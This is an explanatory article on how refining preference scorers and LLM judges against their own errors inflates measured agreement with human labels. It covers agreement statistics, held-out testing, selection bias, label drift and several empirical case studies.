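# How refining a preference scorer on its own errors inflates its measured agreement with people

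## What a hand-built preference scorer is and how it is refined

A preference scorer predicts which of two texts people would prefer. Developers of language models use preference scorers to compare models, filter training data and supply the reward signal during training. Some scorers are neural networks trained on thousands of human choices. Others are hand-built, meaning that a person, or a language model working for that person, writes the scoring rules in a form that anyone can read and edit, such as a list of criteria, a short program or a prompt. Builders usually improve a hand-built scorer by reading the cases it gets wrong and changing the rules until it gets them right. The scorer then tends to agree with people more often on those cases than on new ones.

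The data consist of preference pairs, each with two responses to the same prompt and a human label marking the better one. Several large collections are public. *JudgeProfile* (2026), a study of subjectivity in automated judges, uses sources including votes from the Arena website (where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots), OpenAI's human comparisons of summaries, and Nvidia's HelpSteer2.

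Collecting preference judgments from people is slow and expensive, so developers want to automate it. *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025) lists the main uses of automated preference judgments: ranking models, checking the behaviour of AI agents, curating datasets, and training reward models, which are networks that score another model's responses while it learns. Errors in the scorer carry over into all of these uses.

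### Three kinds of scorer

A pattern library is a collection of text patterns or coded rules, each of which adds to or subtracts from a response's score. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, had GPT-5.5 write one for judging arguments. The program contains lists of evidence phrases such as "according to", hedges such as "usually", sweeping words such as "always" and "everyone", and insults. Fourteen functions each score one quality of a good argument, and the program adds up the scores. GPT-5.5's programs picked the better argument in 81% of 94 pairs without any outside tools, even though they cannot understand sentences.

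Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues (2026), in *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?*, generated much narrower programs, each for a single search query. For a query about the founding date of the Salvation Army, one program looks for the organisation's name, then for a sentence containing both a founding word and a plausible year, and then estimates how much of the passage concerns something else. The average grade from three such programs, rounded down, was 3, the top grade, for a passage about William Booth starting the organisation in 1865, and 0 for a passage that mentions only when the name came into use. Professional assessors had given the same two grades. These programs grade passages one at a time, but comparing the grades of two passages gives a preference whenever the grades differ.

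A rubric is a written list of criteria, often weighted, for scoring a response. In the usual formula, which Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, build into their software, the score is the total weight of the criteria a response meets, divided by the total weight available. Suppose two responses answer the Salvation Army question. Response A gives the right year in one blunt line, and response B is friendly and well laid out but has no date in it. An invented three-line rubric would score them like this:

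| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the right year | 3 | met | not met |
| Has a tidy layout | 1 | not met | met |
| Has a friendly tone | 1 | not met | met |
| Score | 5 in total | 3/5 = 0.60 | 2/5 = 0.40 |

With equal weights, A would get 1/3 and B would get 2/3, so B would win instead. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) argues for weighting because, without it, several minor criteria can together outweigh an essential one, and overlapping criteria give credit for the same property twice. Weights can also be negative. In *MoReBench* (2025), a test of moral reasoning, the rubric instructions set weights from +3, for a criterion without which the response is fundamentally flawed, to −3, for an error severe enough to make the response harmful. In Rao and Callison-Burch's version, penalties reduce the numerator, only positive weights count in the denominator,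 and the software limits the result to the range 0 to 1.

An LLM judge often decides whether a response meets each criterion. This is a language model that the builder prompts, usually with a rubric, to score or compare responses. *CodeJudgeBench* (2025) distinguishes pairwise judges, which receive both responses and pick the better one, from pointwise judges, which score each response separately. A pairwise prompt for the Salvation Army question might contain the question, both responses, a statement that the right year matters far more than layout or tone, and a request for a short explanation followed by a verdict.

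Prompts in working systems are longer. The guide *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* includes one from Honeycomb, a software company whose assistant turns plain-English questions into database queries. The prompt contains a description of the query language, guidelines, and three worked examples, each with a written critique and a verdict of "good" or "bad".

Small choices in such a prompt can greatly affect how often the scorer agrees with people. On the argument pairs, Dhole and colleagues ran a small model, Qwen3-14B, as a rubric judge in two ways. It agreed with the human preference on 64.9% of pairs when it marked each criterion as met or unmet, and on 90.4% when it scored each criterion from 1 to 10. Part of the gap comes from ties. The met-or-unmet version gave both arguments the same total in 17 of the 94 pairs, and Dhole and colleagues count a tie as a miss when they calculate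 accuracy.

### The refinement loop

Builders refine pattern libraries, rubrics and judge prompts in much the same way. A revision is one change to a scorer, and the loop that produces revisions has five steps:

1. Run the scorer on a batch of labelled pairs and record its choice for each.
2. List the pairs on which the scorer's choice differs from the human label.
3. Read those pairs and look for something they have in common. Perhaps in a dozen of them the scorer picked a padded response because one of its rules rewards bullet points.
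4. Revise: add a rule, reword a criterion or change a weight. In this case the builder might halve the bonus for bullet points.
5. Rescore the same pairs. If agreement has gone up, keep the revision. Then go back to step 2.

Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) report a real case like the bullet-point example in *Codifying the Judge*. They had a coding agent edit a set of judging programs that were too easily swayed by rich formatting, and the agent removed the bonuses for numbered lists, bullets and colon headers. Adding rich formatting to one of two equally good responses changed the verdict in 23% of cases before the edits and 14% afterwards. But the formatted response won in 53% of cases after the edits, up from 49%, which shows that a revision can fix one fault and make a related measure worse.

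At Honeycomb, people ran the refinement loop by hand. The guide's author sent the company's domain expert, Phillip Carter, a spreadsheet of queries with the judge's critiques and verdicts. Carter added his own, and the author rewrote the judge's prompt where the two differed. Agreement passed 90% after three rounds. While reading the judge's reasoning, Carter also noticed that he had been inconsistent about some edge cases, so refinement can also shift the human labels towards the scorer's.

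*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) automated the whole loop at Meta for LLM judges that pass or fail code changes. The labels come from test results and from whether engineers merged the change, rather than from preference pairs, but the steps are the same. Each round runs the current prompt on about 125 labelled changes. When the judge disagrees with a label, a language model receives the judge's verdict and reasoning along with the correct label, and proposes edits to the prompt. Every new reason to fail a change must come with a new reason to pass one, because otherwise the judge drifts towards rejecting everything. A second call applies the edits under a length limit. The loop stops when agreement reaches a target, when no disagreements remain, or after five rounds.

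The speed of the loop depends on the cost of rescoring. With an LLM judge, each revision means paying for a new run over all the pairs. Programs run locally for almost nothing. Huang and colleagues put the one-time cost of generating 80 judging programs at about $7, compared with $364 for having GPT-4 label 20,000 pairs. This low cost is an advantage, but it also leaves little to stop a builder from repeating the loop fifty times.

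### Agreement, kappa and alpha

Agreement is the share of pairs on which the scorer's choice matches the human label. It is easy to overinterpret, because a scorer can match some labels without telling good from bad. In the test data of Shahidi and colleagues, 72 of 85 code changes were good, so a judge that passed every change would agree with 85% of the labels without catching any of the bad ones.

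Kappa and alpha subtract the agreement that chance alone would produce. Take 100 invented pairs in which both the person and the scorer choose either the first or the second response:

| | Person chose first | Person chose second | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer chose first | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Scorer chose second | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

They agree on 50 + 20 = 70 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.70. If the two made their choices independently, at the same overall rates, they would both choose the first response with probability 0.70 × 0.60 = 0.42 and both choose the second with probability 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12. Chance agreement is therefore 0.54. Cohen's kappa is the observed agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most there could have been:

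kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) ≈ 0.35

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If the builder shuffles which response comes first, so that people choose each position half the time, chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is twice the agreement rate, minus one.

Krippendorff's alpha uses disagreement instead and equals 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement). Observed disagreement is 0.30. Expected disagreement is the probability that two choices drawn at random from all 200 in the table, 130 for "first" and 70 for "second", would differ. That probability is 2 × 130 × 70 / (200 × 199) ≈ 0.457, so alpha is 1 − 0.30/0.457 ≈ 0.34.

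For one scorer and one set of two-way labels, alpha and kappa are usually close. Alpha is worth the extra work when there are more than two raters, when some labels are missing, or when the labels are ordered grades and small disagreements should count less than large ones. Agichtein and colleagues use it for the last reason, on relevance grades from 0 to 3. Shahidi and colleagues report Scott's pi, an older statistic. According to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, alpha approaches pi in large samples when there are two raters and unordered categories.

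Judges with similar raw agreement can have quite different kappas. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) compared LLM judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 samples. GPT-5-Thinking agreed with the majority 75.3% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 73.9%, but their kappas were 0.44 and 0.27. These figures imply chance agreement of roughly 56% for GPT-5-Thinking and 64% for Gemini, so chance accounts for more of Gemini's agreement.

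### Refinement, validation and test sets

These statistics are calculated the same way for any set of labelled pairs, but their meaning depends on which set is used. The builder reads the scorer's errors on the refinement set while revising the scorer, and uses the validation set only to choose between versions. The test set plays no part in writing or choosing revisions, and the builder scores it after freezing the scorer. Agreement on the refinement set is called in-sample agreement, and agreement on the test set is called held-out agreement.

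Shahidi and colleagues used three sets in their main experiment: 127 code changes for refinement (their "training split"), 85 for selecting the final prompt and 85 for the test. Huang and colleagues used 500 pairs from each dataset to set thresholds and decide which programs to keep, and measured accuracy on up to 5,000 others. A project can also use just two sets. In *Poli-Bias* (2026), a study of political bias in language models, the researchers revised a judge prompt on 20 response pairs in at most two rounds. They kept another 179 pairs locked until they had frozen the prompt, then scored them once.

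Any agreement rate also carries sampling error, because a different draw of pairs would have given a somewhat different figure. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the items in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger population. For a score that is either right or wrong on each item, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the agreement rate and n is the number of pairs. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side. At 70% agreement on 100 pairs the standard error is 4.6 percentage points and the interval runs from about 61% to 79%. Halving the error takes four times as many pairs.

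The formula assumes independent pairs, so the interval can be too narrow when several pairs share a prompt. It also accounts only for random sampling error. If the builder has already revised the scorer to fit these particular pairs, the interval is centered on an inflated agreement rate.

### An invented example

Suppose a builder has a pattern library and a refinement set of 200 preference pairs, each labelled by one person. In 140 of the pairs, one response is clearly better, and 90% of people would choose it. The other 60 are near-ties, on which people split evenly. These numbers are invented, and the builder does not know this breakdown. With only one label per pair, the builder cannot tell the near-ties from the clear pairs, or identify the 14 or so clear pairs whose label came from the dissenting 10%.

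The first version of the library matches 130 of the 200 labels, which is 65% agreement. The standard error is √(0.65 × 0.35/200), or 3.4 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 58% to 72%. This interval is still fair because nobody has revised the library yet. The remaining 70 pairs are the builder's list of disagreements.

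## Why agreement rises more on the refined pairs than on new ones

The builder works through the 70 disagreements, adding rules and changing weights. These revisions fix 40 of the errors but break 5 verdicts that were correct. The library now matches 130 + 40 − 5 = 165 of the 200 labels, so agreement rises from 65% to 82.5%.

Then the builder collects 200 new pairs of the same kind. The first version of the library also scores 65% on these. The revisions change its judgments on 30 pairs, correcting 18 and making 12 wrong, so the refined library matches 136 labels, or 68%.

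| | Refinement set | New pairs |
|---|---|---|
| First version matches | 130 (65%) | 130 (65%) |
| Errors fixed | 40 | 18 |
| Correct verdicts broken | 5 | 12 |
| Refined version matches | 165 (82.5%) | 136 (68%) |

Optimism is in-sample agreement minus the agreement expected on new pairs. If the builder should expect 68% on new pairs, optimism is 82.5 − 68 = 14.5 points. Measured agreement rose by 17.5 points, of which 3 were real improvement. The statistician Bradley Efron used the word "optimism" for this kind of gap in 1986, as *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression* (2021) recounts.

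On the refinement set, 40 of the 45 changed verdicts were improvements, because the builder wrote each revision to fix errors they could see. On new pairs, 18 of 30 were improvements, which is not much better than chance. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) reports a similar pattern after GPT-5 revised a prompt for deciding whether a courtroom statement is hearsay. Accuracy rose from 76% to 96% on 25 cases whose outcomes GPT-5 could see, but on 49 unseen cases the new prompt fixed seven answers and broke six.

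Four things can make agreement rise more on the refined pairs than on new ones: rules that fit only one pair, rules that fit noise in the labels, keeping whichever version scores best, and changes to the criteria or labels. They often occur together but work differently.

### Rules that fit single pairs

Suppose that in one refinement pair people preferred the recipe that mentioned a cast-iron pan, but the library scored the other one higher. The builder adds a bonus for "cast-iron", which corrects that verdict and raises agreement on the 200 refinement pairs by half a point. The rule will rarely apply to new pairs, and when it does, it is about as likely to hurt as to help. Ten such rules would add 5 points on the refinement pairs and almost nothing on new ones. They would also explain why the revisions in the example changed 45 verdicts on the refinement set but only 30 on the new pairs.

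Machine-learning researchers call a rule that covers few training examples a small disjunct. *Learning When Training Data are Costly* (2011) cites earlier studies that found much higher error rates for such rules than for rules that cover many examples. One would expect this, since a builder who writes a rule for one pair has only one observation to base it on.

Deleting every narrow rule would be a mistake, though. A penalty for a leftover placeholder such as "[insert name]" might also rest on a single pair, yet it would be right almost everywhere. *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning* notes that events seen only once in training can improve accuracy on new cases, and that useful narrow rules are hard to tell from noise. The refinement set can't show which rules are useful, because a useless rule also fixes the pair that prompted it.

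Prompts and rubrics can collect narrow rules too. *TextReg* (2026) says that overfitted prompts grow longer and accumulate "narrow, sample-specific instructions". It warns that such a prompt may do well on held-out examples from the same source and fail only on harder or slightly different tasks.

Mitra and Mahmud directly tested how much an optimizer gains from seeing the cases it is scored on. Using an earlier version of their method, they had GPT-5 refine a hearsay prompt and scored it on 64 cases. The final prompt got 73.4% of the cases right when they withheld them from GPT-5, and 95.3% when they supplied them as feedback. This was a single small experiment, but a difference of 22 points on identical cases is hard to attribute to chance.

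In their main experiments, Mitra and Mahmud told GPT-5 to prefer general rules over patches for particular items and not to reuse the scenario of any case it had seen, even with the names changed. These instructions did not close the gap, since the hearsay prompt that went from 76% to 96% came from a run that used them.

### Fitting noise in the labels

A revision can also fit the labels too closely. We can estimate how many of the 70 disagreements come from noise, because 60 of the 200 refinement pairs are near-ties and one person in ten dissents on the rest.

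If the first version does no better than chance on near-ties, it disagrees with about 30 of those 60 labels. The other 40 disagreements are on clear pairs. To match 100 of the 140 labels there, the library must pick the better response about 108 times, because 0.9 × 108 + 0.1 × 32 ≈ 100. In about 11 of those 108 pairs the label came from a dissenter, so the library was right and the label counted against it. That leaves about 29 genuine mistakes:

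| Source of disagreement | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Near-ties | 30 |
| Clear pairs with a dissenting label | 11 |
| Genuine mistakes by the library | 29 |

The builder fixed 40 disagreements, so at least about 11 of the fixes moved the library towards a label that was effectively random or came from a dissenter. These fixes would have felt the same to the builder as the others, because someone who reads a near-tie knowing which response was chosen can usually find a reason for the choice, such as a warmer opening or a shorter list, and turn it into a rule.

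After a fix on a near-tie, the scorer matches one more label in the refinement set, but on average it is no more likely to match another person's label for the same pair. A fix that follows a dissenting label makes the scorer agree with fewer people, since nine in ten would have sided with the old verdict. The 82.5% agreement is suspicious because a scorer that always picked the better response in clear pairs would match only about 0.9 × 140 + 0.5 × 60 = 156 labels, or 78%.

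Efron's theory gives an exact expression for this effect. Write each label and each verdict as 1 if the first response wins and 0 if the second does. The squared difference between them is then 1 for a disagreement and 0 for an agreement. For squared error, *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (2017) gives

optimism = (2/n) × the sum over all pairs of Cov(label, verdict)

The covariance measures how much the verdict on a pair depends on which way its label happened to come out. It is zero if the verdict doesn't depend on the label. If the builder always revises until the verdict matches, the covariance equals the variance of the label, which is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for a near-tie and 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for a clear pair. Doubling the covariance gives the false agreement, which is 0.5 of a pair for each near-tie and 0.18 for each clear pair.

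A library that reproduced all 200 labels would therefore have an optimism of (60 × 0.5 + 140 × 0.18)/200 = 27.6 points. Counting directly gives the same answer, since the library would score 100% on the original labels and 72.4% on fresh labels for the same pairs. The formula covers only fresh labels from new people on the same texts. On new texts, rules that fit single pairs widen the gap further.

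### Keeping the best of many versions

Measured agreement can be inflated even if the builder never reads a pair. Suppose the builder writes 20 versions of a scorer, each of which would match 65% of labels in the long run. On 200 pairs the standard error is 3.4 points, so the 20 scores will scatter around 65%, and the builder will keep the version with the highest score, which will probably be above 65%.

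To find how high that score tends to be, measure each version's error in standard errors and treat the errors as independent draws from a normal distribution. One draw falls below x with probability Φ(x), so all K draws fall below x with probability Φ(x)^K. For K = 20 this reaches one half at x ≈ 1.82, which means that the top score is as likely as not to be more than 1.82 standard errors too high. The average is slightly higher:

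κ(K) = ∫ x · K · φ(x) · Φ(x)^(K−1) dx

Here φ is the normal density, and κ(20) ≈ 1.87. The expected inflation of the winner is

κ(K) × √(p(1 − p)/n) = 1.87 × 3.37 ≈ 6.3 points

So the winning version would agree with about 71% of labels on the refinement set and 65% on new pairs. The table lists the inflation, in percentage points, for other cases where every version's true agreement rate is also 65%.

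| Versions tried | 50 pairs | 200 pairs | 800 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9 | 3.5 | 1.7 |
| 20 | 12.6 | 6.3 | 3.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 7.6 | 3.8 |

Inflation grows slowly with the number of versions and shrinks with the square root of the number of pairs. The approximation √(2 ln K), which some textbooks use in place of κ(K), is accurate only when K is very large. Hu and Tang (2026) point out in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* that it gives 1.67 instead of 1.03 for four versions.

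Real versions are rarely independent, because most are small edits of the same scorer. Hu and Tang split the error in each version's measured gain into a part shared by all versions and a part specific to that version. The shared part shifts every score equally, so it doesn't affect which version scores highest. If two equally good scorers disagree on a fraction q of the n pairs, the version-specific part has a standard error of √(q/(2n)). With 200 pairs and 10% disagreement, this is 1.6 points, and the best of 20 versions looks about 3 points better than it is, instead of 6.3 points if the versions were independent.

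Usually some versions really are better than others, so part of the winner's lead is real. In Hu and Tang's model, the real share is s²/(s² + e²), where s is the spread in true quality and e is the standard error of each version's own part. When s and e are equal, half the lead over the average version is luck. Hu and Tang tested this on language models that rewrote their own instructions for tasks such as sorting questions by type. When only 16 items were used to choose the best rewrite, the winner's lead on held-out items was between 1% and 51% of its measured lead.

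The builder selects revisions by keeping those that raise measured agreement. If most proposed revisions are harmful, this rule keeps the ones that happen to score well by chance. A revision that truly lowers agreement by one standard error of the measured change will look like an improvement about 16% of the time. In those cases, the measurement is too high by 1.53 standard errors on average, so the builder sees a gain of about half a standard error when agreement has actually fallen by a whole one. In Hu and Tang's experiments, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round beat the version they were meant to replace.

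Reusing the same pairs also partly limits the inflation, because each new revision has to beat a score that luck has already raised, so fewer revisions are accepted. Hu and Tang's data are consistent with this, though they did not isolate the effect. An inflated score can also block real improvements. In Hu and Tang's preregistered runs, the final score on the selection items was still 13 to 20 points above held-out accuracy when there were 16 items and 1 to 5 points above when there were 256.

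### Changing the criteria or the labels

So far the labels have stayed fixed while the scorer changed. In practice builders also change their minds about what a good response is.

The best-known study of this is *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024), which presents EvalGen, a tool for writing automatic checks on a language model's output. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several candidate checks for each criterion, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. Meanwhile, the user grades individual outputs with a thumbs up or thumbs down, and EvalGen keeps the candidate checks that best match those grades.

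Nine people who build products with language models tried the tool for up to 40 minutes each, thinking aloud. The default task was to check a model that extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets, without treating hashtags as names. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they kept working these out as they graded. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift and observed two forms of it.

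Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two people first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns. Another noticed that the model sometimes wrote "Nike" where the tweet had "#Nike", and was no longer sure what the rule about hashtags meant. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," this participant said. Several went back to change earlier grades, but one twice marked an output as bad only to stay consistent with previous grades.

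A qualitative study with nine participants can show that drift happens, but not how much it inflates agreement. The invented example shows how the inflation happens. Suppose the builder rereads the 70 disagreements before revising anything, decides that 15 could have gone either way, and switches those labels to match the library. Agreement rises from 65% to 72.5%, although the library has not changed. The review is one-sided because the builder never looks at the 30 or so near-ties on which the library happened to match the label. A full review would have switched some of those labels too, so that they no longer matched the library.

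Seeing a model's answer also directly affects how people label. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, ran an experiment in which 410 annotators marked the themes in quotes from community conversations. Five people labelled each quote, and the majority decided. On one set of 200 quotes, GPT-4's F1 score (a measure that combines missed themes and false alarms, where 1 is best) was 0.47 against labels from people who worked unaided and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text. GPT-4's answers were identical in both comparisons. One theme, about basing vaccine decisions on data, appeared 4 times in the unaided labels and 19 times in the assisted ones.

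Some of that movement may have been correct, since a suggestion can draw attention to a theme that a tired annotator missed. There is also a good case that revising criteria is a legitimate way to learn what one wants. Shankar and colleagues compare it to teachers who adjust a grading rubric after reading some of the students' work and then regrade the earlier papers. They doubt that the criteria would have settled with more time, and they question whether a fixed set of true labels exists. On this view the first label was provisional, and it would be unreasonable to keep judging a scorer against it. Phillip Carter's discovery at Honeycomb that he had been inconsistent about edge cases was useful for the same reason.

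Whether it is reasonable to revise the labels depends on whose judgment the scorer is supposed to predict. A company's expert can revise their own considered view, but a builder has much less standing to overrule public votes, and a "corrected" label may just be the builder's own taste. In both cases, agreement on the revised pairs is weak evidence because the labels and the scorer were adjusted to match each other. If people then label new pairs under the revised criteria without seeing the scorer's outputs, and agreement stays high, the revision reflects a real preference.

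### How large the gap could be

One limit on optimism comes from counting the scorers that the builder could have ended up with. Start with a single scorer, fixed in advance. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, the chance that its agreement on n random pairs exceeds its true agreement by more than ε is at most exp(−2nε²). A scorer that takes b bits to specify is one of at most 2^b possibilities. The chance that any of them is off by more than ε is therefore at most 2^b × exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a small probability d and solving for ε gives the description-length bound:

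ε = √((b ln 2 + ln(1/d)) / (2n))

With probability at least 1 − d, no scorer that fits in b bits has an in-sample agreement more than ε above its true agreement. Thirty bits can record which of 30 candidate rules to include, or ten weights with eight possible values each. With b = 30, n = 200 and d = 0.05,

ε = √((20.8 + 3.0)/400) ≈ 0.24

so the bound allows a 24-point gap. For one scorer fixed in advance, b is 0 and the limit is about 9 points.

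The bound covers every possible scorer at once, so unlike ordinary error bars, it holds however the builder chose among them, including by reading the errors. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applies similar reasoning to what an analyst learns from the data. If everything learned fits in k bits, it can lead to at most 2^k different next steps. A builder who submits 30 revisions and hears only "keep" or "discard" for each receives 30 bits, far fewer than one who reads 70 disagreements in full.

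The 24 points are a worst case. The bound has to hold for all of about a billion scorers, while a real builder tries perhaps a few dozen and has sensible reasons for most of them. The calculation also adds up the scorers' failure chances as if they all failed on different samples, but similar scorers tend to fail on the same ones. The bound quickly becomes useless for longer scorers. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), a 100-token prompt takes about 1,560 bits, and the bound on 200 pairs is about 165 percentage points. *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) proves that a guarantee covering every model and every kind of data needs a number of examples at least on the order of the prompt's length.

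Actual prompts often do much better. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes an automatic search that imitated an overeager prompt engineer. It wrote a short description of each class of image for CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text. The search built each description one token at a time, trying the whole vocabulary and keeping whichever token reduced the training error most. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the resulting prompts had an error of 2.3% in training and 2.8% in testing. When Akinwande and colleagues randomly changed some of the training labels, accuracy fell on both the training and test images, so the search could not fit the false labels.

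They explain that most possible prompts are gibberish. They replace the count of all prompts with a language model's estimate of each prompt's probability. A prompt with probability P then takes log₂(1/P) bits to encode, so natural phrases need few bits. This lowers the upper limit on CIFAR-10 test error from 12.8% to 6.3%.

These results came from large datasets. When Akinwande and colleagues ran the search on only 20 CIFAR-10 images per class (200 in total, the same sample size as the invented refinement set), training error was 2.0% and test error was 13.8%, a gap of almost 12 points.

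Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025), in *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, looked at this smaller scale and note that the earlier bounds give no useful limit below about 1,000 examples. They told the language model what the task was before it judged how natural a prompt sounded, and this gave a meaningful limit on error from 150 to 300 online comments labelled for hate speech. The limit was still loose, at 47% for a prompt whose measured test error was 11%.

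The prompt tuned for accuracy alone was a long sentence listing race, religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation and intent to cause harm. Its error was 8.7% in training and 14.1% on the test. A prompt tuned for the bound, "Is this hate speech?", had an error of 13.1% in training and 11.2% on the test. The confidence intervals for the test errors overlap, so the short prompt may not be better, but unlike the long prompt's, its training error did not understate its error on new comments.

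Evidence that prompts overfit little is only limited reassurance to someone refining a preference scorer on 200 pairs, because preference labels are much noisier than the names of objects in photographs. Akinwande and colleagues' search also used only error rates, whereas a builder who reads the disagreements can write a rule to fix any one of them.

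## What happened when refined scorers met new data

Several research teams have refined a scorer and then tested it on new cases. Many compared scores for single texts with human grades instead of using preference pairs, but they revised their scorers in much the same way.

### Correcting programs after reading their errors

Agichtein and colleagues ran the most direct test, using programs that each grade search results for a single query. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote three programs for each query, typically about 70 lines long and consisting mostly of regular expressions (patterns that match text). Trained assessors at NIST, the US standards agency that organises the TREC search evaluations, provided the human grades.

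Agichtein and colleagues gave each of seven TREC collections a fixed role. They developed the prompts for Claude on the 2019 and 2020 web-search collections and used the 2021 collection as a pilot. After the pilot they changed the design, for example by averaging three programs instead of using one, so the 2021 scores are not fully independent of the method. They then ran the frozen prompts once on each of the four test collections: two more years of web search, a set of news articles and a set of abstracts about COVID-19.

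Once they had settled the main design, they tried four ways of correcting the programs' errors. Claude made the revisions, and they measured alpha on passages outside those used for the correction:

| What Claude revised or wrote | Change in alpha on other passages |
|---|---|
| The shared code that turns a program's answers into a grade | −0.014 to +0.003 over four rounds |
| A block of guidance in its own prompt | −0.010 |
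| Each query's programs, after seeing their errors on 16 labelled passages | +0.002, −0.005 and +0.006 |
| Grading guidelines for each year, based on 10 labelled queries | −0.017 (2019) and −0.037 (2021) |

The shared code had the most data. Claude revised it using 57 queries from 2019 and 2020, and the other 37 queries from those years served as the test.

The repairs to individual programs show optimism most clearly. Claude wrote these programs after seeing the 16 labelled passages, then saw which of the 16 they still got wrong and revised the code. Errors on these passages fell by about two thirds, from 9–12% to 3–4%, which is about one repaired passage per query. But on the nearly 190 other passages for each query, alpha moved by 0.006 at most.

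These results do not rule out a small benefit, because two rewrites of the same program can differ by as much as 0.024 in alpha on one collection, which is more than most of the changes in the table. The clearest result is the loss of 0.037 in 2021, which has a confidence interval that excludes zero. Agichtein and colleagues also used each year's labels to fit a rule that turns the programs' answers into grades, and it lost 0.02 to 0.05 on queries it was not fitted on.

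Labels did help when Claude saw them before it wrote anything. In this version, the prompt included 16 graded passages for the query, four from each grade. Claude had to write general rules that would give these passages their grades, without referring to the passages by their wording. Alpha on the remaining passages rose from 0.613 to 0.756 in 2019, from 0.483 to 0.649 in 2020 and from 0.653 to 0.750 in 2021.

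The test collections are better evidence because nobody had used them to design the method. Alpha rose from 0.549 to 0.702 on the 2022 web-search collection and from 0.507 to 0.626 on the COVID-19 abstracts, but only from 0.392 to 0.424 on the news articles. The gains would probably be smaller in practice, because Agichtein and colleagues chose four passages from each grade using grades that a builder deciding which passages to label wouldn't have yet.

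### One judge's agreement fell while the others' held

LLM judges can overfit too, but the best example is harder to interpret. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) studied whether language models stay faithful to facts that contradict what they learned in training. Nine models turned short lists of true, altered or fictional facts into sentences in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a Slavic language with about 25,000 speakers in Germany. An LLM judge rated each text's faithfulness from 1 to 5.

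The researchers rated 540 texts and repeatedly revised the judge's prompt so that DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview would match their ratings. After freezing the prompt, they rated another 108 texts. They then ran the final prompt on both samples with DeepSeek, two other models, and GPT-5.6 Sol at two levels of reasoning effort.

The main statistic is quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a rating that is off by four points counts sixteen times as much as one that is off by one.

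| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 tuning texts | Weighted kappa, 108 new texts | Exact matches, tuning | Exact matches, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high effort | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low effort | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

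Kochelka and colleagues read DeepSeek's fall as a sign of overfitting. The results fit that reading, because DeepSeek was the judge they had used for tuning and the only one that did much worse on new texts. Some of the prompt's instructions may have corrected mistakes that DeepSeek made on particular texts among the 540. A model that had never made those mistakes would have gained little from those instructions, so it would have had little to lose on new texts.

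Harder texts seem unlikely to explain the result, since every other judge's rate of exact agreement with the human ratings was 3 to 6 points higher on the new texts.

Chance is more plausible. DeepSeek's exact matches fell by 6.7 points, and the standard error of that difference is about 5.3 points, so a fall of this size could easily come from the draw of texts. The fall in weighted kappa looks more serious, but it could come from very few texts. Weighted kappa is

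1 − (mean squared difference / mean squared difference expected by chance)

Suppose the human and DeepSeek ratings each have a variance of about 2 and similar averages. If the two sets of ratings were unrelated, their mean squared difference would be about 4. Over 108 texts, a fall of 0.205 in kappa would then correspond to an increase of 0.205 × 4 × 108 ≈ 89 in the total squared difference. Five or six texts with ratings four points apart could account for that increase.

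Misses of that size also tend to cluster. In the full set of 102,492 outputs, DeepSeek and Kimi differed by four points on 3,337. About 80% of these were in Upper Sorbian, and many of the disagreements were about whether the text was in the right language or had just copied the input. A judge that misapplied one rule could produce several large misses.

How the researchers drew the samples complicates the comparison further. Most of the models' texts were good, so a random sample would have contained few low ratings. To get more, the researchers selected texts using DeepSeek's own scores under the first version of the prompt. DeepSeek had given some good texts low scores by mistake, so this method probably collected more of its mistakes than a random draw would have. That could make DeepSeek look worse than the other judges on both samples. It would explain the fall from the tuning sample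 to the new one only if the new sample contained a larger share of these misjudged texts, which is possible because low-scoring texts were scarce. The tuning sample was supposed to include 180 texts with the lowest score but had only 66.

Run-to-run variation is too small to explain the fall. Two more runs of DeepSeek on the 540 texts gave weighted kappas of 0.592 and 0.568.

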